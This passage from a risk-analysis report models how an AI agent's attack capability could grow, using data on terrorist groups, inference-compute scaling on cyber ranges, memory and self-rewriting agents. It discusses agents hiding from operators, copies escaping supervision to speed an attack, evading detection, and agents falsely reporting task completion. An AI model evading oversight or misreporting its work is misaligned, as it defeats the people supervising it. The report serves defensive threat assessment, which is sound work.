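Johnson has described the role of learning in different ways. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* quotes him saying that the curve is the one "associated with learning". But in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, Johnson (2011) denies that the theory depends on learning, and lists extra manpower and changes on the military's side as other possible causes. He also objects that without reliable counts of insurgents by province, nobody can verify that growing numbers drove the acceleration. Clauset and Gleditsch reply that the race is also hard to test, because Johnson and colleagues don't specify which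 real events change the lead. Extra manpower, learning and a failing defence can all produce the same curve, so the timing of attacks doesn't show which of them caused it.

### Experienced groups are not deadlier per attack

Clauset and Gleditsch also found no sign that attacks become more severe as a group grows. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed an average of 5.1. The correlation between experience and deaths per attack was −0.024, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Large groups kill more people in total because they attack more often.

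*Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2014) looked for escalation in the smaller attacks between one big attack and the next, defining a big attack as one that killed at least 21 people. Only 68 of 2,849 groups had a sequence of attacks suitable for this analysis. In those groups, deaths per attack first fell and then rose as the next big attack approached, and attacks also became more frequent. Groups that never carried out a big attack showed no such pattern.

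The rise in deaths is small. In Martens and colleagues' fitted equation, deaths per attack fall by about 0.35 midway through the sequence and then return almost exactly to their starting level. Martens and colleagues also merged attacks that a group carried out on the same day, so a group that attacked more often could appear to kill more people per attack. Their results are compatible with Clauset and Gleditsch's, because the trend leading up to one particular attack may differ from the trend over a group's lifetime.

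*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) gives a stronger reason not to assume that attackers' growth will always be limited to more frequent attacks. It compares repeated attempts in three very different fields and finds that, among those who eventually succeeded, performance improved along with pace. The paper also criticises both the labour model and the race model for making no prediction about how performance and pace are related.

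More frequent attacks can still raise the risk considerably, even if a group becomes no more skilled. In Martens and colleagues' data, 3.5% of attacks killed 21 or more people. If each attack independently had that chance, a group would have a 30% chance of at least one such attack in ten attempts and a 97% chance in a hundred. Real groups differ too much in their aims for these figures to be forecasts, but they show why a threat model needs separate variables for the number of attempts and what each attempt can achieve.

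The worst outcome can also come early, because a new group's deadly attacks were about as likely to be extremely severe as an experienced group's. If an AI actor could cause the specified harm with its starting profile, an analyst who focuses on the bootstrapping steps may overlook the shortest route.

### How groups learn, and where learning fails

To find out how a group improves, researchers have to study individual organisations. Brian Jackson led a RAND project that did this for five groups, including the Provisional IRA and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Jackson, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *Aptitude for Destruction, Volume 2*, describe learning as the link between what a group wants to do and its ability to do it. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) divides that learning into four processes:

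- A group *acquires* information, for instance from its own attempts or from outside teachers.
- It *interprets* the information by working out what succeeded or failed, and why.
- It *distributes* the result to the members who need it.
- It *stores* the knowledge so that the group keeps it when members leave, die or go to prison.

A breakdown in any of these can prevent a group from turning experience into capability. For example, a cell may discover something useful but be arrested before telling anyone, or a group may record every failure but misunderstand why it happened.

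Some knowledge is also harder to pass on. The political scientist Michael Kenney distinguishes technical knowledge, which a manual can convey, from practised skill, which people acquire by doing a task repeatedly and adjusting to circumstances. To pass on a skill, an experienced person usually has to spend time with the learner, while a document may take only minutes to distribute.

The Provisional IRA kept learning throughout its fight against British rule in Northern Ireland, from about 1970 until its last ceasefire in 1997, though it had to replace many members. A specialist engineering department preserved technical knowledge so that it outlasted any one local unit, and the department and the British army repeatedly adapted to each other's methods. In the later 1970s, the IRA moved from large local companies towards small cells, so that a captured member could betray fewer people. Small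 cells also make it harder to spread what one of them has learned.

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but mastered only part of what it attempted. Its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring 6,252, according to Lawfare. Its biological weapons programme failed, though Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive non-state programme of its kind yet uncovered. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used key insiders' accounts to reconstruct the difficulties the cult had with its chemical and biological weapons programmes.

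Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference much as Kenney did. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that biological work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas people with suitable training can do chemical work by following a recipe. The cult's organisation may also have held it back. Lawfare cites the columnist David Ignatius, who describes such cults' emphasis on secrecy and hierarchy as self-limiting.

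Bleek concludes that Aum's repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, so a threat model should allow a committed actor to retry. Aum could pay for further attempts, but these apparently brought little improvement at the steps that depended on practised skill. When a threat model gives an actor more money or staff, it should raise the actor's capability at a step only if there is evidence that people or systems with those resources perform that step better.

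### What carries over to an AI actor

The labour explanation applies to AI more directly than the learning one, because a running copy of a model can do the work of a recruit. Clauset and Gleditsch argued that terrorist attacks are hard to mass-produce because people have to plan each one around a particular target. They expected this limit to hold even for attacks on computers "without advances in general artificial intelligence". An AI agent that can plan an attack by itself is the exception they allowed for.

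Terrorist groups gained members because attacks made them better known, but publicity doesn't give an AI agent more copies of itself. An agent can do more at the next step only if it gains money, machines, access or a reusable finding from the current one. If a step yields none of these, its growth term should be zero, however often the agent repeats the step.

Human groups can also lose a skill when the only member who has it is arrested. Deleting one AI copy removes nothing that the other copies have stored, and the copies can share a finding at once, while people have to teach one another. But copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a measure that stops one of them, such as revoking a shared password, may stop them all. An analyst who assumes that capability can rise across many copies should therefore assume that it can also fall across many copies.

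The need for practised skill limits an AI actor more on some steps than on others. An agent that writes software can run it, see the error and try again within seconds, so it can practise in the same place where it will attack. For laboratory work, the agent would need people or equipment and would learn at their speed. Secrecy can also slow an agent. Messages and new copies leave traces, so an agent hiding from its operator may have to communicate less than it could.

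The terrorist record also overstates growth to some degree, because failed groups drop out of it. If half of all groups attacked every 200 days and stopped after five attacks, while the other half attacked every 20 days and continued, the average delay would fall from 110 days to 20 after the fifth attack, even though no group had sped up. In Clauset and Gleditsch's data, only a minority of groups got past ten attacks (they give the share as 13% in one place and 23% in another). Their curves for the four most prolific groups show that individual groups can accelerate, but selecting groups by number of attacks favours those that did.

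So a curve built from surviving groups shows only how an actor grows if it survives. The analyst has to estimate separately the chance that defenders don't stop the actor early, and multiply the curve by that chance.

With that correction, the shape of the curve suggests that the growth term for a repeated step should shrink with each repetition. With b at 0.57, as in the example above, the attack rate rises by 48% from the first interval to the second but by only 6% from the ninth to the tenth. An actor that earns money the same way ten times, or scouts ten similar networks, probably gains most from the first few. A constant growth term suits a pathway whose steps bring different kinds of advantage, such as money, then a tool, then access.

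The rate at which terrorist groups speed up their attacks isn't worth applying to AI agents, since it varies enormously even among human groups. In Clauset and Gleditsch's fitted model, the middle half of delays between a group's first and second attacks fall between about one month and two years. They estimate that a typical religious group took 400 days to reach a pace of about one attack every five days, while a typical nationalist group took 2,103 days. Their estimates of β range from 0.1 for five reactionary groups to 1.7 for 17 religious ones. The 4.4 years from first attack to twelfth reflect how long people take to recruit, train, hide and recover from arrests. An agent that needed an hour per attempt would make its twelfth attempt within half a day, and an analyst can't estimate from the terrorist data how much it would have improved by then.

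## Estimating growth from more inference compute

More inference compute is probably the quickest of the four routes to greater capability, and it is the easiest to measure. Testers run the same model on the same tasks with a small token budget and then a large one, and compare the results. On simulated cyberattacks, success has risen by a roughly constant amount each time the budget grew tenfold. An analyst can therefore estimate the growth term from the gain per tenfold increase and the number of tenfold increases the actor could obtain on the way to the harm.

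Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this "inference gain" and list it among three ways a system can improve without a better underlying model. The other two are better software around the model and access to restricted assets.

### Why the same model does better with a larger budget

A model can reason for longer before it acts. It can also take more actions, such as running a program, reading the error and fixing the code. It can start again if it fails, or make several attempts and select the best one.

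Testers distinguish between serial use of compute, in which the model makes one long attempt and builds on its earlier work, and parallel use, in which it makes several shorter, independent attempts.

Repeated attempts help an actor more when it can check the results. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into an account on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The actor gets the full benefit because it can see whether it is logged in. But if it has to guess whether a defender has noticed the intrusion, 20 guesses may be no better than one, because it can't tell which guess is right.

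Real attempts are also less independent than this. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents, an ordinary model needed five attempts per task to solve half of the tasks and ten to solve 60%, presumably because the tasks left after five attempts were mostly the hard ones. If every task had the same chance of being solved on every attempt, the model would have solved 75% in ten attempts.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the broadest comparison of these uses of compute. It tested six models on five sets of non-cyber tasks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and continued. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was correct.

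The table shows how much the models gained when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the tested maximum. It also shows what happened when McFadyen and colleagues split the maximum budget among ten shorter attempts.

| Tasks | Increase in budget | Gain in percentage points | Success with one long attempt | Success with ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M to 10M tokens | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
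| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |

The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts solved it, so it assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. That is realistic for code that either runs or doesn't, but less so for medical advice, where the actor might choose a bad answer even if one of the ten is good. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised success by 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether they were right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't.

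Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only when each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro this took at least 23 million. A long intrusion probably resembles the software tasks more than the exam, since the attacker has to build on what it has already found. The newest models also gained less from splitting the budget, and some did worse on the mathematics.

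### What happened on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. These are closer to a harm pathway than separate tasks are, because the attacker has to complete many steps in order. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

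AISI found that performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The attacker needed no special skill to get this gain. On the industrial range, however, even the most recent models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the seven models, completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 corporate steps with 10 million tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it averaged 16 steps with up to 100 million, so a tenfold increase in tokens added about six steps. If each further tenfold increase added the same number, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, about 400 times the largest token budget AISI tried.

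At a fixed token budget, switching from Opus 4.6 to the first version of Claude Mythos Preview added about six steps, the same gain as giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens. With the same 100 million tokens, that version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the industrial range in 3 of 10.

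Extra tokens can sometimes make up for a weaker model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a set of difficult science questions. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power needed about 14 times as many tokens to match the larger model's score. But beyond a certain point, more tokens stop helping the smaller model.

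### Late successes and newer models

Testing a model with a small token budget can make a difficult task look impossible. AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

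Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, many of which stopped improving early. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models improved faster with more tokens on AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks, though all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more reliably, but the reduction in tokens per solved task was less consistent.

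AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows the same pattern when difficulty is measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its "80% time horizon" is the length of hacking task that a model completes four times out of five. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

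That budget increase is a factor of 20, or 1.3 tenfold increases, so the horizon grew by a factor of 4 to 4.5 per tenfold increase. An analyst who has only an older model's curve should expect larger growth from the current model on hacking tasks. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Reading a growth term off the curve

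To find g, the analyst compares the log-odds of success at the actor's old and new budgets, as in the earlier before-and-after test. To extend a measured curve, the analyst needs its slope at the largest tested budget. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that slope by dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.30. For example, if success rises from 42% at 25 million tokens to 45% at 50 million, the slope is 3 / 0.30, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. If that slope held, success would reach about 55% at 500 million tokens.

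The same gain in percentage points produces different growth terms depending on where the actor starts:

| Success before | Success after a tenfold increase | Growth term (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 1.21 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.54 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.81 |

In the four-step example earlier, the pathway's chance of success passed 1% when g was slightly above 0.5. A slope of 10 points could correspond to a g above or below that threshold, so the analyst can't copy one value of g to every step.

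AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The growth term would be 2.1 across 1.4 tenfold increases in tokens, or about 1.5 per tenfold increase. Only compute that the actor gains along the pathway belongs in g. If the tester used 2 million tokens but the actor has 50 million from the outset, the starting profile is wrong and the actor's capability hasn't grown.

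Analysts can also count retries twice. McFadyen and colleagues' curves already include repeated submissions within an attempt, so an analyst who takes g from such a curve and then lets the actor retry each step without using more of its budget will overstate the risk.

An average over many tasks may be a poor guide to any one step. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model needs for a particular task varies within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. The curve for that task is therefore S-shaped, with success rare below a certain budget and then rising quickly. Average success rises smoothly with the logarithm of the budget, in a nearly straight line, because different tasks reach that point at different budgets.

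A tenfold increase in inference compute could therefore do almost nothing for one step and turn another from nearly impossible to likely. No model in AISI's tests completed the corporate range with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a pathway depends on one difficult step, the analyst should test that step, or something very similar, at several token budgets. For each budget, the analyst should measure what share of the runs that reached a given step passed it, because a count of steps completed on a range isn't enough.

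Such tests may not always need the largest budget. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

### How many tenfold increases an actor could obtain

On a log-linear curve, each tenfold increase in inference spending produces the same gain in capability. An actor that starts with $1,000 and earns $9,000 can increase its spending tenfold. Earning another $9,000 would add only 28% as much capability as the first $9,000 did. The same amount of money therefore adds the most capability for actors that start with very little.

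AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At $60 for 50 million tokens, the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur would pay for an attempt 17 times as long, or 1.2 tenfold increases in tokens. A professional's $10,000 would buy 2.2 tenfold increases, and a crime syndicate's $1 million would buy 4.2. If token prices fell tenfold, every actor could afford one more tenfold increase. How the actor would obtain the money or machines needs a separate estimate.

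Few tests go nearly that far. AISI mentions a model that used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software, which is 1.3 tenfold increases above 50 million. An analyst who gives the crime syndicate all 4.2 tenfold increases is mostly extrapolating.

Time also limits serial use. If an agent processes 100 million tokens a day, one attempt of 1 billion tokens would take ten days, and one of 10 billion would take more than three months. An actor in a hurry would have to use the rest of its compute to run parallel attempts or divide the work among copies, and estimating its growth would require a different curve.

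### Converting compute into days

A second method estimates how long an attack would take instead of how likely each step is to succeed. It suits large operations that consist mainly of work the model can already do. The time in hours is

T = W / (N × V × F),

where W is the number of hours skilled people would need, N is the number of copies, V is their speed relative to a person, and F is the share of their actions that serves the attack. An agent under supervision may have to keep F low and spend most of its time on its assigned work.

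Suppose an operation needs 10,000 hours of human work. Twenty copies of an AI model that each work five times as fast as a person and devote 2% of their actions to the attack would finish it in 5,000 hours, or 208 days. Ten times the compute would run 200 copies, which would finish in 21 days. If the original 20 copies escaped supervision and could devote all their actions to the attack, they would finish in about four days. In this example, escaping supervision shortens the operation more than a tenfold increase in compute does.

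The analyst needs the risk of detection to turn the result back into a probability. If defenders have a 1% chance of discovering the attack each day, it has a 12% chance of staying hidden for 208 days and an 81% chance for 21 days. However, 200 copies may be easier to notice than 20. If running 200 copies raised the daily risk to 10%, the chance of staying hidden for 21 days would be about 11%, and the extra compute would not have improved the actor's chance of success.

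The formula assumes that the copies can divide the work perfectly and that each copy can do every part. If the model cannot do one of the steps, T is meaningless. The analyst can use the capability curve to check whether the actor can do the hardest steps, and the formula to estimate how long the rest would take.

### Where the measured gains may not carry over

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than most well-defended networks because they have no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

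A longer attempt usually involves more actions on the target's machines, each of which might reveal the attacker. Suppose a tenfold increase in tokens raises a model's success on an undefended range from 40% to 50%, and each tenth of the longer attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The short attempt, which carries that risk once, then succeeds 38% of the time, and the long one only 30%. Tokens spent on reasoning, or on rehearsing against the actor's own copy of a system, don't add to this risk. Heavy use may still be noticed where the model runs, through an unusual bill or suddenly busy machines.

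On some tasks, extra compute also stops helping. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the industrial range before it reached the industrial equipment, and on HealthBench every model levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues analysed the corporate-range curves of five models, two of which had nearly stopped improving by 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the later version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score.

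Even where agents keep improving, the gain from each tenfold increase in inference compute may not stay constant. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four sets of tasks. All four kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase shrank after an early peak. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, likewise draws agents' returns to extra spending as flattening sooner than people's on most current tasks. A straight-line projection, which assumes a constant gain, is therefore cautious for a model already past its peak, but it may underestimate one whose gains are still growing.

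*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' heavier token use didn't lead to higher success rates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AISI results, because the paper compared how many tokens agents happened to use, and an agent may use more because it is struggling. AISI varied how many tokens the models were allowed to use, which is what changes when an actor gains compute.

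The measured gain also depends on the testers' set-up. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore ties each success rate to a stated combination of model, method, tools, tasks and budget. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple scaffold and regard their results as a conservative lower bound. An actor with better software might get more from the same number of tokens.

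A rational actor would stop well before it ran out of money. AISI and Irregular calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This falls at first as larger budgets allow more successes, then rises once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An actor that can start again would do better to abandon an attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and begin another, but one with a single chance at the target might keep spending.

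## Estimating growth from tools, memory and learning during a task

An actor can also gain capability by keeping something from earlier work. A larger token budget lets an agent spend longer on its current task, whereas a note, a program or a better working method can help with every later task too. The measured effects vary widely. Some agents have more than doubled their scores by rewriting their own software, while agents that relied on out-of-date experience did much worse than agents with none. An analyst therefore needs to test the particular agent on the particular kind of step, at the start and end of a long run.

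### What an agent can keep

The simplest mechanism is in-context learning. A model's output depends on all the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. If an agent's command returns an error showing that a server runs old software, the error stays in the window and affects the next command. The agent loses the finding when the session ends or newer text pushes it out of the window.

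An agent with persistent memory also writes the finding to a file or database, and the scaffold puts relevant entries into the context window in later sessions. An entry may be a raw record of what the agent did or a general rule it inferred from such records.

An agent can also save a working program instead of a description. For example, it can reuse a network scanner it has written instead of working out every command again. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built a library of skills this way. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that Voyager couldn't rewrite the mechanism by which it improved.

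More recent agents can edit the code of their own scaffold, for instance to change how it divides up a task. An agent with access to its model's weights can also retrain the model on its own successful attempts.

| Mechanism | What remains when the run ends | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Nothing, unless the agent saves it | No |
| Persistent memory | Notes, records and rules | No |
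| Tool library | Programs that the agent can run again | No |
| Rewritten scaffold | A new version of the agent's software | No |
| Retraining on its own successes | A new set of weights | Yes |

A developer who checks only that an agent's weights match the tested version would miss every change in this table except retraining.

### What an attacker gained for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a threat model. It examines how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for less than $36. The attacker had no stronger model to consult and no human hints. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download.

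The main tests came from InterCode CTF, a set of hacking problems from a competition for high school students. In each problem, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, so it knows at once whether it has succeeded. After removing ten broken problems, Wei and colleagues set aside 54 for practice and 36 for testing. They gave the attacker five "degrees of freedom":

| What the attacker changes | How it works | What the budget allowed |
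|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | The agent starts afresh after each failure | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| Length of an attempt | The agent gets more rounds of action and response | No further gain in a single attempt beyond 40 rounds, which took 2.5 hours |
| Instructions | The model reads its last failed attempt and revises the instructions for the next | Up to 15 attempts |
| Weights | The attacker retrains the model on its successes at the practice problems | One round of retraining, which took 7.1 hours including tests |
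| Workflow | The model rewrites how the agent works, and the attacker keeps the best version | About three rewrites |

How much these options help depends on whether the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues call a target "stateful" if it retains the effects of earlier actions, like a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. They gave the attacker only one attempt at such targets, so any practice had to happen elsewhere. In a "non-stateful" setting, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can reset it and try again.

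The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test problems in one attempt. In the non-stateful setting, using the budget raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 81%. Revising the instructions after each failure was the most effective change.

In the capability model, a rise from 58% to 81% is a growth term of about 1.1. Most of that rise came from retrying, and only a little from learning. Over ten attempts, the average number of unsolved problems fell from 16.2 to 6.7 for the agent that learned from its failures through revised instructions, and from 15.1 to 7.3 for the agent that simply retried with the original instructions. They ended up solving 81% and 80% of the problems respectively, a difference in log-odds of about 0.1. An analyst who already allows for retries should add only that 0.1 for learning.

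Wei and colleagues retrained the model on only 33 successful attempts. After five passes through these attempts, it did better than the original on unseen test problems. After ten passes, it produced less varied solutions and gained less from repeated attempts at a problem. With the numbers of chips they used, collecting the successes and retraining the model would have taken about 40 minutes. This is far less than the weeks suggested earlier for modifying an existing model, but the change was also much smaller than a successor model would normally involve.

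The gain may not carry over to harder problems. Wei and colleagues also tried two more difficult sets, Cybench and NYU CTF. Lengthening each attempt from 10 to 30 rounds reduced the average number of failures on InterCode CTF from 18.7 to 15.1 out of 36, but on Cybench only from 38.0 to 37.5 out of 40, and on NYU CTF from 194.9 to 193.2 out of 200. With the longer attempts, the number of NYU CTF failures that occurred because the scaffold couldn't read the agent's output rose from about 14 to about 61, probably because the long text made the agent lose track of the required format. Extra rounds helped the agent finish problems that were nearly within its ability, but did little for the rest. Newer models start from a higher level, so the 40% figure shouldn't be applied to them, but the experiment can be repeated with any model the actor could obtain.

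### When memory helps and when it does harm

Experience can make a model more reliable without retraining. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) found in one experiment that giving a small model lessons from past tasks reduced its reasoning errors on tool-use tasks from 22 to 14. The effect depends heavily on what the agent stores.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) let agents build memory over ten rounds of practice in simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They then froze the memory and tested the agents on unseen tasks. The table shows average success across three models and the three kinds of task. The figure for the agent without memory is the average of its nine published scores.

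| What the agent kept | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| No memory of earlier tasks | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules inferred from past attempts | 49.0% |
| Both records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary advice written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

By these averages, keeping records gives a growth term of about 0.5, and adding temporary advice brings it to about 0.8. Stored rules did worse because a rule that works for one task may fail on another, and the agent tends to apply it anyway. In the worst case, a method that stores such rules cut one model's success rate on household chores from 29.3% to 7.2%.

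After a bad rule is deleted, an agent may infer it again from records of the mistaken actions it took while following the rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it. A defender who deletes an agent's written harmful lessons but leaves its logs in place could face the same problem.

Other studies found that more memory isn't always better. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks after researchers added errors to its initial memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that when a model repeatedly condenses its notes, they can help at first but can later leave it worse off than having no notes. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), simply keeping earlier work in the context window was a strong approach.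 A dedicated memory system called ACE gained 8.6% from experience and ranked tenth, although it cost more than any other system, at $62.80 per run.

Experience can also become wrong when the world changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents use a simple calendar, task list or mail service, then silently changed one detail, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest. When the documentation didn't explain what such numbers meant, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with valid experience always succeeded, but those with out-of-date experience succeeded only 23% of the time. The drop from 63% to 23% is a growth term of −1.7. Most of the agents that failed reported completing the task.

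The experienced agents had stopped checking, with at most 6% consulting the documentation before acting. More practice lowered success after the change, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten in a version with complete documentation. Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped. Telling them to check the result of each action raised success from 23% to 69% where the documentation was incomplete, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

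These results suggest that the moving-target defences described earlier may also lead an attacker to act confidently on false information. An analyst shouldn't rely on this too heavily, because Xu and colleagues tested short tasks and none of the strongest available models. One of their six models also checked its work every time and nearly always recovered.

### Agents that build tools and rewrite themselves

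A saved program is easier to check than a written rule, because the agent can run it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent that repaired code over 12 rounds. The agent tested each proposed skill before saving it, and used it only on the family of tasks it came from. It accumulated 63 skills and scored 0.055 higher on average than an agent that never updated its memory. It scored 0.063 higher than an agent that used a single library for every task, which implies that the single library was slightly worse than no updates. A tool that an actor writes at one step may therefore be useless or distracting at a different kind of step.

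The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent and kept the weights of its underlying model fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive, had it study its failures and edit its code, and then tested the result on programming problems. The system archived every version that could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a weaker version sometimes led to a better one later.

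The agents developed better ways to view and edit files. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The second improvement uses more inference compute, so an analyst who adds a separate growth term for compute could count part of the gain twice.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the improvements carried over between two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot:

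| Test | Original agent | Best rewritten agent | Growth term (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench problems used during the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 1.39 |
| Polyglot problems used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% | 1.33 |
| All Polyglot problems | 14.2% | 30.7% | 0.98 |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% | 0.90 |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% | 0.26 |

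The last two rows are the best guide for a threat model, because an actor usually has to apply what it has learned to a new kind of task. Using the first row for the growth term would overstate the weakest transfer by a factor of five. But the last two rows only cover transfer between kinds of programming, and what an actor learns from programming would probably help it less in deceiving an employee.

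However, a better scaffold can still help after the model that wrote it is replaced. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the agent from the SWE-bench search on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent on the same model. An actor that switches to a stronger model partway along a pathway may therefore be able to keep the improvements it has made to its scaffold.

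The SWE-bench search took about two weeks, longer than the hours to days suggested earlier for this route. Some agents make smaller changes as they work. Live-SWE-agent, for example, writes and improves its own tools while solving a software problem, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its agents, but people had designed the procedure that determined what each agent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. The resulting system's score rose from 0 to 0.71 at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and from 0.06 to 0.37 at designing rewards for training a robot. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at a median of 0 on both tasks.

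Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then moved agents from these runs to a new task, grading mathematics solutions, and measured how much each could improve a basic grader in 50 tries. Hyperagents improved the grader substantially. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine barely improved it, even after people had adapted that system's procedure to the earlier tasks. This is some evidence that skill at improving agents can itself improve and transfer. They say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, so a growth term that increases with every step would go beyond the evidence.

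### Why a higher benchmark score may not mean a more capable agent

Some of these gains reflect familiarity with a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The paper-review agent in *Hyperagents* started at 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, even though the underlying model had some ability to judge papers. Part of its improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. The basic mathematics grader also started at 0 for this reason, so its improvement may include the same effect.

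Selecting the highest-scoring version of an agent can also produce an apparent gain. Suppose a search creates 80 versions, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tests each one on 50 problems. By luck alone, the best version would score about 45% on average. Reporting that score would make it look much better than the others, even though all 80 are equally capable. This effect may explain part of the gap between the Darwin Gödel Machine's 38.0% on the Polyglot problems used in its search and its 30.7% on the full set.

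A model may also have seen the problems in training, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider likely for SWE-bench. Such exposure inflates scores both before and after the agent improves, but not necessarily by the same amount, because a better scaffold may help the model reproduce answers it has already seen.

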